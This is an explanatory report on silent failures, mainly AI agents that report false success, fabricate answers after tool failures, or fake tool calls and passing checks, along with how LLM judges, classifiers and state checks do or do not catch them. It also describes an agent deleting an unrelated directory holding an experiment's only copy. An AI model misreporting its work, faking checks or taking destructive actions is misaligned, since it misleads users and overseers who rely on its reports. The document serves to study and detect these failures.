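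In every incident review, reviewers can ask who or what discovered the failure and what would have discovered it sooner. This is especially useful when discovery depended on a side effect, as it did for the users in Lou and colleagues' study. Microsoft's reviews include a question about why detection was delayed, and Ganatra and colleagues found 973 completed monitoring repairs from one year of these reviews. So asking does lead engineers to improve their monitors, but the study didn't measure whether they then noticed later failures sooner.

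After an incident, reviewers can search old data for a signal that should have warned them. A manager at Microsoft describes a colleague doing this after a major incident. The colleague compared what was holding up database queries before and after a change to the database's settings. Hindsight can mislead this kind of search, because among thousands of measurements, some will have risen before any given incident by coincidence. Engineers should therefore check how often the same signal rose during the previous year when nothing was wrong. If it rose every week, an alert based on it would mostly produce false alarms.

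Fault injection and practice drills start from an imagined failure, so nobody has to notice a real one first. The evidence on debriefs applies more directly to these exercises than to real outages, because most of it comes from people discussing simulated tasks afterwards, much as a team might after rehearsing the loss of a database.

Once a review has identified a flaw, engineers can look for it in other systems before it causes trouble there. A company that finds its backup store empty, for example, could try to restore a backup of every database it owns. Knight Capital didn't look for the same flaw in its other systems after its test data reached the market in 2011.

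Checking software for known kinds of mistakes and failures has the best direct evidence of finding problems that people would otherwise miss. Aspirator found bugs by looking for known mistakes, and Oathkeeper detected later failures using rules derived from earlier ones. Both tools searched automatically, however, and an engineer with a checklist may do worse.

Companies may not often apply what they learn from one incident to other systems. In Ganatra and colleagues' sample, about 8 of the 579 repairs extended an existing alert to similar situations, such as from one computing environment to another. That count covers only changes to monitoring, so it leaves out any team that searched its other products for the same bug.

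A search for silent failures also tends to find the long-lasting ones, which reviews tend to miss. Suppose the invented company has 40 new silent failures every year, 20 that last a month and 20 that last three years. On any given day, about 60 of the long-lasting failures are in progress, but fewer than two of the short ones. Engineers who inspect every system that day will therefore find mostly long-lasting failures, provided they know what to look for.

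## AI agents that report success when the task has failed

An AI agent usually ends its work with a message about what it did, and the user often reads nothing else. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, although the airline's database contains no record of this. The customer has no reason to complain until the money fails to arrive.

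This is a **false success**: the agent reports a task as done when the state of the environment, meaning the databases, files and other systems it was supposed to change, shows that it isn't. Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel a train ticket, and the railway's rules require an identity check first. There are four possible outcomes that matter here:

| What happened | What the agent reports | Outcome |
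|---|---|---|
| It checked the customer's identity and cancelled the ticket | "Your ticket is cancelled" | True success |
| The railway's system rejected the cancellation | "I couldn't cancel your ticket" | Honest failure |
| The railway's system rejected the cancellation | "Your ticket is cancelled" | False success |
| It cancelled the ticket without checking the customer's identity | "Your ticket is cancelled" | Corrupt success |

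The term "corrupt success" comes from Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*. They tested three models, including GPT-5, as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. Between 27 and 78 per cent of the runs that counted as successes had broken at least one of six requirements. The exact percentages are doubtful because the requirements are strict (ignoring one of the customer's questions is enough to fail) and GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own. But the distinction is useful, because comparing the database with the agent's report exposes a false success, while finding a corrupt one requires somebody to check the steps the agent took.

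A report is "false" if it is inaccurate, whatever the agent's motive. An agent that misreads an error message can write the same sentence to the customer as an agent that hides one.

### How often a reported success is false

Advani used tau2-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service tasks. One language model plays the customer and another plays the agent, which can look up and change records. After each run, a program compares the final state with the one a correct run would have produced. Advani collected 9,876 published runs by eight families of models from around the end of 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The final state was wrong in 1,730 of these runs.

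Advani then sorted the failures by searching the agents' closing messages for typical phrases. "Successfully" or "you're all set" counted as a claim of success, and "unable to process" or "transferring you to a human" as an admission of failure. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases, whose messages matched both kinds of phrase or neither. A person who labelled 200 of the clear cases agreed with the search on 91.5 per cent of them.

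| | Runs | Failures | False successes, as a share of failures | False successes, as a share of announced successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 7% |

Operators need the last column because they see the announcements but don't know which runs failed. The column is based on the assumption that the agents announced all 8,146 true successes. They would then have announced 8,762 successes in total, of which 616, or 7 per cent, were false. If all the unclear messages were also false claims, the share would be 11 per cent.

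False successes made up 13 per cent of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In its false successes, it tended to infer that the requested change must have worked, without checking the database.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the state independently and, if the phone still doesn't work, say so before the agent closes the case. This may well be why false successes were so rare there, but Advani presents the link as a hypothesis. There were only 15 false successes, and telecom tasks differ from airline and retail tasks in other ways too. The search phrases could also explain part of the gap, since they include words like "refund" and "reservation" and might miss a false "your data should work now". But even if every unclear telecom case was a false success, the share would rise only to 21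 per cent, less than half the share in retail.

Advani's second set of runs comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps for email, payments or music. The runs are now mainly of historical interest because the models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, date from about 2024. The agents write either "success" or "fail" into a database when they finish, so their reports need no interpretation. They wrote "success" in 75.8 per cent of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status. They reported about 2,000 successes overall, so roughly seven in ten were false. Advani left out two other agent designs because they always wrote "success" when they finished.

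### Models from 2026

Newer models still misreport their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, to review collections of files, for instance to audit the security of a billing service or to check mathematical proofs. Every collection was small enough for the model to hold in memory at once, and the agent was instructed to explain how it had scoped its review. A program recorded which files' contents had reached the agent, counting a file if the agent had received even one line unique to it.

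Agents left at least one file completely unread in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 53 per cent of these runs they falsely claimed a complete review, in 28 per cent they did not mention the gap, and in 20 per cent they admitted it. The share of misleading reports, whether through a false claim or silence, ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for the smallest GPT-5.6 model. Assuming the agents correctly reported every complete review, 409 of their 775 claims of a complete review were false, or 53 per cent.

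That is far above the 7 per cent in customer service, but it doesn't mean that agents have become less honest. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. An incomplete review can still find every problem, so they planted defects in the files to see whether the gaps mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the defects, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77 per cent, but anyone reading their reports would know that they might have missed something.

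The figure for real programming work falls in between. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that agents had written for software developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of them. That includes wrong technical explanations as well as false claims of success, so it isn't a rate of false success. In one case from the same collection of conversations, an agent added code to create missing database tables and assured the developer that the tables would now exist. The code skipped every instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did, so none ran. The developer found out after restarting the server and seeing the same errors. In a separate set of cases, in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent conceded the point, the developer needed an average of 4.3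 further messages to sort out the problem.

*Babysitting AI Agents*, a 2026 study of delegation failures reported by users, found that an agent misreported its own actions in about 10 per cent of cases. One user learned only later that an agent had not changed one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. Because the study relies on users' complaints, it can't include false reports that nobody has noticed.

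*CodeActionBench* (2026) provides the data to calculate the operator's figure exactly, as the share of claimed successes that were false. Each set-up made 75 attempts at tasks with a robot arm, and the agent had to say whether it had succeeded without seeing the official result. OpenAI's Astra claimed 57 successes, of which 3 were false, or 5 per cent. Two set-ups with Claude Opus claimed 49 and 41 successes, of which 13 and 11 were false, or about 27 per cent each. Much of this gap comes from ability, since Astra failed only 20 times and the Claude set-ups failed 38 and 41 times. Astra falsely claimed success in 15 per cent of its failed attempts, compared with 34 and 27 per cent for the Claude set-ups. With only 20 failures, Astra's true rate of false claims per failed attempt could be between about 3 and 38 per cent.

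Agents' admissions of failure seem much more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents had to build other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its final program produced the required output, but it had never run the version it delivered. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial or complete failure was wrong. An operator with limited time should therefore check claims of success first.

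### Why agents claim too much

Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations, both based on how companies train these models. During training, a model tries many tasks, and a person or program scores the results. If the scorer can't tell finished work from a convincing description of it, both earn the same reward, and the description takes less work. An honest report that the model read only half the files may even score worse.

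The other possibility is that the training tasks were short enough for the model to do everything it reported. In that case, training neither rewarded nor penalised false claims. When the same model later gets a long and tedious task, doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it. Neither explanation requires an intention to deceive, and Smyth and colleagues didn't test which is right.

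OpenAI has blamed an earlier model's false claims on scoring that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94 per cent of their incomplete reviews. The training may still have helped, since the rate might have been higher without it, and a long review can be completed, unlike the tasks used in the training.

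Some behaviour is harder to explain as oversight. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports agents that simulated a finished run or forged a passing check. Calling this deliberate deception would still require evidence of what the model had registered at the time, such as reasoning in which it notes the failure and decides to conceal it.

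### Language models as judges

People can't read every run, so many companies have a second language model read each one and decide whether the agent succeeded. Researchers usually measure such an **LLM judge** by its **AUROC**, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. For example, if a judge gives two false successes scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two true successes scores of 0.6 and 0.2, it ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUROC of 1.

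Advani tested five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with several different instructions. None scored above 0.64. Making the judges go through a checklist didn't help much, and neither did giving them the full task description with the list of correct actions.

The judges seem to have relied on the agents' tone, so they were best at spotting failures the agents had already admitted. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs that ended in an admission of failure 0.27 to 0.36 points more suspicious than runs that ended in a confident claim, whatever the actual outcome.

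Simple text classifiers did much better. They count the words and word pairs in a message, without interpreting it, and learn from labelled examples which ones are typical of false successes. On tasks they hadn't seen in training, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. An operator who inspects the 10 per cent of runs that one such classifier rates most suspicious will find 72 per cent of the false successes, whereas the best judge found 13 per cent. Half of the inspections will be false alarms.

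Advani also reports that 58 per cent of that judge's alarms and 50 per cent of the classifier's were correct. These two figures aren't comparable, because they imply that nearly half of the judge's test runs were false successes, compared with 7 per cent of the classifier's. If 7 per cent of the judge's test runs had been false successes, only about one in nine of its alarms would have been correct.

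The classifiers' advantage may also be smaller than it looks. A failed run counted as a false success only if it contained a phrase like "successfully", but a true success didn't need to contain one. Some true successes presumably ended with a justified refusal, so a classifier could score well partly by recognising confident phrases. "Has been", "successfully" and "refund of" were among its most important features. When Advani hid the closing message to check for this, the AUROC fell only from 0.932 to 0.924 in an easier version of the test. That is reassuring, but the rest of a run may also reveal whether the task called for a change or a refusal.

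A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored only about 0.69. It needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new field to reach about 0.8. Advani presented the work at a workshop, where peer review is usually lighter than at a main conference.

The AppWorld results don't strengthen the case, although they look even better, with 0.95 for the classifiers and 0.54 for the judges. In that test, both methods had to distinguish false successes from honest failures. All of these runs had failed, so a judge that correctly called every one a failure would have scored 0.5. An operator also doesn't need a classifier to separate the two groups, because the agent's own report of "success" or "fail" already separates them.

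### Newer judges and trained detectors

Rahman and colleagues tested six more recent judges on long tasks. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 caught 82 per cent of the failed runs, but 39 per cent of its alarms were false. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32 per cent, and 34 per cent of its alarms were false.

The summary measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On computer tasks in a text terminal, the six judges scored between 82 and 88 per cent. However, 541 of the 721 runs had failed, so a rule that calls every run a failure would score 86 per cent. On the software tasks, the same rule would score 68 per cent, and only GPT-5.5 beat it, with 70 per cent.

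The same team trained a model much smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro on mistakes that people had marked in real runs, then used it to choose the best of several attempts at each task. The success rate on terminal tasks was 90.2 per cent with this model and 84.3 per cent with Gemini choosing, a difference of about five of the 89 tasks. On software tasks the gain was smaller, 78.0 against 75.8 per cent. Training on labelled failures therefore seems to help, as it did for Advani's classifiers, though by less than the AUROC figures might suggest.

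Yang and colleagues got the best result for a judge by having GPT-6 Astra pick out each claim in an agent's report and compare it with the record of what the agent had done. Its F1 score, averaged over faithful and unfaithful reports, was 93 per cent. The same model with a one-line instruction scored about 80 per cent.

This contradicts Advani less than it seems to. Astra is newer than any of Advani's judges and was also asked an easier question. The record shows whether an agent ran the tests before claiming that they passed, but it may not show that an agent misunderstood the customer and changed the wrong booking. The researchers also determined the correct answers from the same records and left out reports whose claims the records couldn't settle. Advani's finding therefore holds for older judges asked whether a task succeeded, but shouldn't be extended to every judge and every question.

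### Simple rules that look like good detectors

Counting the steps in an AI agent's run can detect failure better than an LLM judge does. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tests both methods on 660 customer-service runs by Llama 3.1, a small, older model. Failed runs tended to be longer, so step count alone gave an AUROC of 0.716. The LLM judge called 99 per cent of the runs failures, and its confidence scores gave an AUROC of 0.433, no better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

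The paper's own detector measures how far the model's internal activations, the numbers the network calculates before each action, are from their usual values in successful runs. It scored 0.787, which is clearly better than 0.5 but not clearly better than 0.716, because 0.716 lies within the detector's margin of error. On failures where no tool returned an error message, it scored only 0.624.

The problem is worse for programs that try to name the step at which a run went wrong. On several sets of runs, always naming the last step was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time. This mostly reflects how the runs are labelled. When an agent gives up, there may be no step that ruined the task, so the convention is to label the point where it gave up, usually near the end. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs and found a step that had put the goal out of reach in only 11 per cent of them.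 For failures of that kind, naming the last step was hardly better than guessing.

Like other detectors, Naagarajan and Streif's also raises many false alarms for each real one when failures are rare. If 1 per cent of runs fail and it wrongly flags 10 per cent of the successful ones, only 6 per cent of its alarms are real, so they recommend using it to choose which runs a person should inspect. Anyone relying on Advani's classifiers should first check how well a count of steps does on the same runs.

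### Checking the state of the system

All this suggests that operators should check the result itself rather than the agent's account of it, in line with the end-to-end argument. Benchmarks can't test this advice fairly because they define success by a check of the final state, so on a benchmark that check is always right.

The study by Rahman and colleagues provides some indirect evidence that automatic checks help expose agents' failures. When reasoning through software tasks, agents overlooked their first mistake in 76 per cent of cases, yet they solved 72 per cent of the tasks because tests often exposed the mistake and then confirmed the repair. In terminal tasks, where the environment gave less useful feedback, agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19 per cent of the tasks. The two kinds of task differ in many other ways, and Rahman and colleagues call these findings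 "directional". But they also found that agents faked results most often in open-ended, science-style tasks, where no automatic check would have exposed the faking.

A check covers only what its author thought of. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, had seven agent systems write or repair security-sensitive code, and examined each result at four levels:

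1. Is the code valid?
2. Does it pass the available functional tests?
3. Does a program that scans for known security flaws find a serious one?
4. Does the code combine input from outside with a dangerous operation, so that an attacker could probably exploit it?

Of 1,030 runs, 170 passed the first two levels but proved insecure when the researchers reviewed them. In one, the agent had to repair a program that let outsiders inject commands. It limited the input's length and renamed some variables but left the dangerous line in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless input. In about half of the 170 cases, the agent had left out a necessary protection; in 31 per cent, it had introduced a new flaw; and in the rest, the protection was too weak.

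Some of the systems had a second agent as reviewer, but it didn't catch these flaws either. All seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so current agents may do better, though the tests would be just as weak with any model. But the researchers reviewed only code that had failed the third or fourth level, so the count leaves out flaws that neither level could detect.

A check can miss side effects in the same way. One agent in Rahman and colleagues' study ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The benchmark scored the task as solved. A better check would also have confirmed that nothing outside the project had changed.

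Outside a benchmark, operators don't know in advance what their database should contain after each conversation, but they can check the agent's claims against it. If an airline's agent says it refunded $686 on a booking, a program can look for a refund of that amount on that booking. This would expose an invented refund, but not a real refund on the wrong booking, because the agent's claim would be true even though the task had failed. Advani's labels don't separate these two cases, so they can't show how many of the 616 false successes such queries would have caught.

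The customer is best placed to catch a wrong booking. The booking system can send the customer a confirmation that lists what it has changed, so that the customer doesn't have to rely on the agent's message. That would give airline customers something like the independent view that the simulated telecom customers had.

### Where no such check exists

A refund leaves a record in a database, but many tasks leave no such record. No query can determine whether a summary of 40 documents is fair, a literature search was thorough, or an explanation of a fault is correct.

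A record of an agent's steps can disprove some claims about its work. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, a mechanical check of the record showed that an agent hadn't opened a file it claimed to have read. The record couldn't show whether an agent had understood what it read, though reading and understanding were related. Agents reported 83 per cent of the planted defects when they had received all the relevant lines, and 2 per cent when any of those lines were missing.

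Catching a false report of success requires a record that the agent can't alter. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into agents that broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls. The program that carries out the tool calls should therefore write the record and store it where the agent can't access it.

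Delegation can also lead to misleading reports, because an agent that hands work to other agents may pass on their reports unchecked. When Smyth and colleagues required six models to delegate, the agents more often opened all the files. But when a review was still incomplete, 83 to 100 per cent of the final reports were misleading, depending on the model.

People have to inspect some of the work themselves to catch the remaining failures. A detector can pick out the most suspicious runs, but it mainly finds the kinds of failure it was built to find, so an operator also needs to check a random sample of reported successes. If inspectors check 100 of these and find 7 false, the true share of false reports probably lies between 3 and 14 per cent. Estimating the share to within two percentage points would take about 600 inspections, and for a task like summarising 40 documents, each inspection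 may mean rereading the documents.

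## Errors that AI systems turn into plausible output

Some false reports by AI agents start with an error elsewhere, such as a failed tool call. A language model works from text, including its instructions, the conversation so far and whatever its tools return. When a tool fails, it may return an error message, an empty result or only part of the data. The model can then treat that output as a normal result and write a fluent but false account.

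Suppose the owner of a web shop has an agent summarise the previous day's complaints every morning. One night the complaints database rejects the agent's password, and a program between the two turns the rejection into an empty list. The agent writes, "No complaints yesterday, so the new packaging seems to be working", and the owner orders more of it. The agent's explanation gave her a reason to believe there were no complaints, whereas a conventional program would have printed only "0 complaints", which might have made her suspicious after a month of ten a day.

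In a gray failure, users can see the trouble even though the monitor gets no sign of it. When an AI system turns an error into plausible output, the user gets a misleading message instead. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run continuously, credits Wu, who studied one such system, with naming this kind of failure "fail-plausible". The survey also describes agents that, when faced with impossible demands, reported outside problems and even system crashes that had never happened. Accurate information partway through didn't correct them.

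### Which faulty replies lead to invented answers

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked the model Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts it could get only from a tool, such as a bank balance. The tool never supplied the facts, and the researchers varied what it returned instead, asking 86 questions for each kind of reply.

| Tool's reply | False answers |
|---|---|
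| Marked "error" (server error or timeout) | 0% |
| Marked "ok", but cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Marked "ok", but empty | 8.1% |
| Marked "ok", but without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| Marked "ok", but out of date or without a current value | 18.6% |
| Marked "ok", but with unreadable characters as the value | 23.3% |
| Marked "ok", but with "[REDACTED]" as the value | 45.3% |

The model gave no false answers when the tool marked its reply as an error. It gave them most often when the tool returned useless text in place of the value. Not every false answer would fool a customer, because Sethi and colleagues also count answers that repeat the useless text, such as a bank balance of "#Zx!!", and refusals that give an invented reason.

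Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents longer tasks with real files and databases. In one experiment, they broke the same tool call in three ways. Agents asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 35.2 per cent of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8 per cent when it returned an empty result, and 16.0 per cent when it reported that the data was unavailable. In one example, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars instead of the correct 48,750.

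When data was cut off, the rate of false answers was 3.5 per cent in Sethi and colleagues' study and 35.2 per cent in the second study. These results do not necessarily conflict, because Sethi and colleagues cut their replies off before the requested value, so it was visibly missing, whereas half a sales table looks like a whole one. For clear errors the rates were 0 and 16 per cent, and the choice of models explains at least part of that difference. In the second study, the small Llama-3.1-8B made something up in 33 per cent of the runs with a clear denial, and DeepSeek-V4 never did. Neither study tested the strongest models of 2026, which may do better.

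Kaynar and colleagues found that when a tool returned incomplete or garbled data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91 per cent of runs, because nothing indicated that it had failed. When a call visibly failed and agents tried it three or more times, they usually reported the failure in the end. The researchers had expected that agents might instead invent answers after many failed attempts.

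### A crisis made from an error message

Wu's study, published in June 2026, covers a personal assistant that he operates himself. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs. One nightly job reads some 290 notes and looks for connections between them. A language model first extracts interesting points from the notes, and a second request then asks a model to combine the points into a digest. One night this happened:

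1. The notes included text from the web with a malformed character, half of a two-part code that has no meaning by itself.
2. The program that packages requests for the model stopped at this character, so it sent an incomplete request.
3. The next program in line rejected the request with error code 400. This was a correct error signal.
4. The job's logging function wrote the error to standard output, the channel on which a program passes on its results. The script that had started this step took everything on that channel to be extracted points, and stored lines reading "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
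5. The second request gave these lines to a model and asked for connections across different fields. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
6. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

Wu thinks the model wrote about a platform in trouble because that is the most probable story for text full of error codes. The explanation is plausible, but he didn't test it.

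A change to a single line broke the chain. In simplified form:

```
log() { echo "$1"; }         # before: the message joins the results
log() { echo "$1" >&2; }     # after: the message goes elsewhere
```

The characters `>&2` send the message to standard error, a separate channel for diagnostics. The script no longer collects output from that channel, so the message never reaches the model.

This change doesn't recover the notes, because the first step would still fail on the same character. The second request would now contain an empty list, which is safer than a list of error codes but still risky, since a fifth of the empty results in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment led to invented answers. Wu also cleaned up malformed characters and instructed the model not to invent things.

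### Triggers, amplifiers and concealers

Wu divides the causes of nearly every incident into a trigger that sets it off, an amplifier that spreads the damage, and a concealer that hides it. In the false crisis, the malformed character was the trigger, the script that treated log messages as results was the amplifier, and the fluent digest would count as the concealer. In other incidents, the concealer was a status file that always read "ok" or a filter that held back alerts at night.

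Amplifiers and concealers are latent conditions, like the leak in Google's Shakespeare example. Wu's division is useful because it makes reviewers ask separately why nobody noticed the failure. GitLab's five whys about its deleted database did not include that question.

He argues that fixing only the trigger is cosmetic, because another strange character will always arrive from the web. A system has a limited number of mechanisms that amplify or hide failures, he says, and its operator controls them. In one case, somebody fixed a script that used a module without loading it. Two days later, an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight other scripts. A guard then skipped the new safety check in all eight because its designer had set it to continue after errors.

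"Cosmetic" is too strong a word when the trigger also destroys something, as the malformed character did by blocking the notes. Repairing amplifiers can also cause problems. Wu built a program that compared the jobs he had declared with the jobs actually scheduled and corrected any differences. It caused three incidents before he made its audits read-only.

### Twenty-two incidents in eight weeks

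Wu wrote a full review of each of 22 incidents and sorted them by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|
| A quirk of the environment | A quirk stopped the program that watched the others, and nobody noticed for seven days |
| A wrong assumption in the design | A program expected a fixed number of lines from a model. The model left one out, and every later field moved up by one |
| An error that gets lost or loses its cause | A provider's free quota ran out, but the alert only read "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
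| Fabrication | The platform crisis |
| A forgotten step or a misleading diagnostic tool | A new job passed its tests but never ran, because nobody added it to the schedule |

Most of these mechanisms could occur in any software. Wu considers only fabrication, which accounts for four incidents, specific to language models. Yet one of those four needed no model: when a request to a model failed, a conventional program filled the weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that a model had written it. The result was believable enough to go unnoticed for weeks.

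The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the shortest case, the agent wrote "task complete" in a file that the system handled specially because of its name. From then on, the agent answered every message with a code that another program removed before delivery, so the user received nothing. Mistakes in the code generally surfaced quickly, while the failures that went unnoticed for long periods involved settings, permissions and connections between programs, which no test covered. Wu estimates that finding a silent failure took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it.

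People caught about 70 per cent of the failures by noticing something odd about the system's output, such as a digest that looked shallow or a missing message. Meanwhile, 4,286 tests and 827 other automatic checks mostly passed.

That comparison understates the tests' value. Errors they caught never became silent failures, so their share of the discoveries had to be close to zero. The 70 per cent also comes from one system with an unusually attentive operator. Wu classified the incidents with an AI, Anthropic's Claude, which also co-wrote the reviews and the paper, and nobody independent repeated the classification. Wu has published the reviews, so others can check the details, but the percentages describe his system and not AI agents in general.

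### An audit of the checks

Wu asked whether the automatic checks in place beforehand could have caught each of the first 15 incidents. They would have fully caught none and given a partial warning of two. He judged that the checks added afterwards would, at least in part, stop the same kind of failure in 13 of the 15 cases.

The zero is weak evidence of how good the original checks were. If a system's checks stop 90 of every 100 failures, an audit of the ten that become incidents will still find that the checks prevented none. Wu's explanation of the misses is more informative. In 12 of the 15 cases, nobody had thought of that kind of problem, so the checks didn't cover it and running them more often wouldn't have helped.

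The figure of 13 is a prediction by the people who wrote the new checks. Wu supports it with a trial in which he recreated ten known incidents and six suspected weaknesses. The checks caught all 16, but only after he added some to cover gaps the trial exposed. He concludes that checks are better at preventing repeat failures than new ones. This fits the results of Oathkeeper, which did much better on failures related to those it had learned from than on others.

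### Incomplete replies from scientific tools

Wu's system produced its own error messages, but an agent can also get faulty material from outside. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) examines this in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases. The agent sends a request to a wrapper, which is code that translates the request and passes it to the database's API, the interface programs use to access the database. The reply returns the same way, and each stage can drop information.

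The team had a language model compare websites, manuals and code to propose likely failures, then tested these by giving an agent concrete questions. Two of the researchers checked 198 test cases for 15 databases and confirmed 91 silent failures. They traced 52 to the API and 25 to the wrapper. Some examples:

- A search of EMDB, a collection of molecular structures, returns at most 1,000 of more than 61,000 entries. An agent may describe these as all the matches.
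- The website ClinicalTrials.gov states clearly when a trial has posted no results. The agent gets a reply marked as successful, with an empty list of outcomes.
- ChIP-Atlas, a database about how cells regulate genes, gives a statistical score equal to −10 log₁₀(q), where q is small for strong evidence. A score of 500 therefore means that q is 10⁻⁵⁰. The agent read it as a count of 500.

Singh and colleagues use the term **silent amplification** for a minor limitation in an early step that leads to a stronger false claim in a later one, as when the results of a limited search are reported as a statement about the whole database. They noticed that the agent usually disclosed obvious failures, such as a rejected login, but often did not mention that results might be incomplete. This agrees with the experiments on faulty replies.

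The team chose its questions to provoke failures it already suspected, so the 46 per cent failure rate (91 of 198) can't be applied to requests in general. The division between API and wrapper is also rough. The paper attributes one example to the agent's interpretation, but the agent never received the relevant field because the wrapper had left it out. Some other cases are features that a website has but its API lacks. By the definition used here, those become silent failures only when an agent answers as though nothing were missing.

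### Looking for unusual runs

Operators could also try to recognise a faulty run by its shape. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, tested this on two systems in which several agents share the work. One answers questions about the stock market and the other helps with research and writing. For each run the team recorded 16 features, such as the number of steps, the time taken and the amount of text processed. A run counted as anomalous if it met any of three conditions:

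- It departed from the path that an expert had laid down for the question.
- It used the same agent or tool more than once.
- Its record contained an error status.

XGBoost, which learns from labelled examples of normal and anomalous runs, correctly classified 98 per cent of the stock market runs and 95 per cent of the research runs. SVDD, which learns only from normal runs, reached 96 and 90 per cent. Both did better than labelling every run anomalous, which would have been right for 62 and 64 per cent of runs.

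It is less clear what the classifiers learned. Any run with a repeated call was labeled anomalous, so a program could partly reconstruct the labels by counting calls. The counts of tools and steps were among the most important features. Errors with a recorded status also aren't strictly silent. In the stock market test, XGBoost missed 13 of 438 anomalies. These were largely the most silent failures, short runs that took a wrong path without repeating anything or raising an error.

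The shop owner's false summary would probably count as normal under Pathak and colleagues' labels, because her agent called the right tool once, received a reply marked "ok" and then wrote the summary. The researchers list missing details in an answer as a type of silent failure, but their labels don't cover that type.

The paper reports 4,275 stock market runs, but its counts of 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous runs add up to 4,725. The larger number is probably right, because it fits the published accuracy. Well over half of these runs were anomalous, which is unlikely in normal use. SVDD wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the normal runs. At that rate, if only one run in 100 were anomalous, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

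Later work is more cautious. In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) had agents solve escape-room puzzles in which every step has a known answer, so a program could label each mistake automatically. The 25 detection methods they tried depended heavily on labelled examples, and their performance varied with the model behind the agents. Mistakes that start a chain of others were among the hardest to detect. Ma and colleagues also note that Pathak and colleagues had not yet released their data, so others could not check the high scores.

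Methods that look for repetition are weak at catching an agent that stops too soon. In tests by Naagarajan and Streif, a detector of repeated cycles had an AUROC of 0.670, lower than that of a simple step count. *TrajAD* (2026) alters successful runs to create faulty ones and trains a small model on both. The model is designed to halt an agent before its next step, which could prevent the agent from turning an error message into a plausible account, but mistakes planted by researchers may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

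### Defences and what they leave open

Keeping diagnostics out of data ended the false crisis. Wu now has a program that checks all his scripts for log messages on the wrong channel. He also removes system alerts from the agent's conversations. Earlier, an alert had remained in the chat history, and when the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model told him to give a scheduling program access to his whole disk.

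This separation can't help when a tool returns only half a sales table, because the table contains no diagnostic text to remove. Sethi and colleagues suggest that the code around a tool should turn an unusable "ok" reply into an explicit error. Their results make this promising, but they haven't tested it. The code would also need a definition of a complete reply, such as the expected number of rows.

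In one benchmark, instructing the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" about a tool's reply before answering reduced false answers from 14.1 to 0.87 per cent. A simple program can also read this status line. However, every tool reply in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have had a perfect score. Anyone who uses the instruction should also measure how often the model rejects good data.

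Kaynar and colleagues instructed agents never to invent a value. This reduced the rate of invented answers from 17.3 to 13.7 per cent overall, but for partial data the rate rose from 38 to 40 per cent because the agents did not detect that anything was missing. Using a second model to supervise the agent, and code to check the agent's answer against the tools' replies, reduced the overall rate to 10.8 per cent. For partial data the rate was still 32.1 per cent, because a total calculated from half the rows agrees with those rows.

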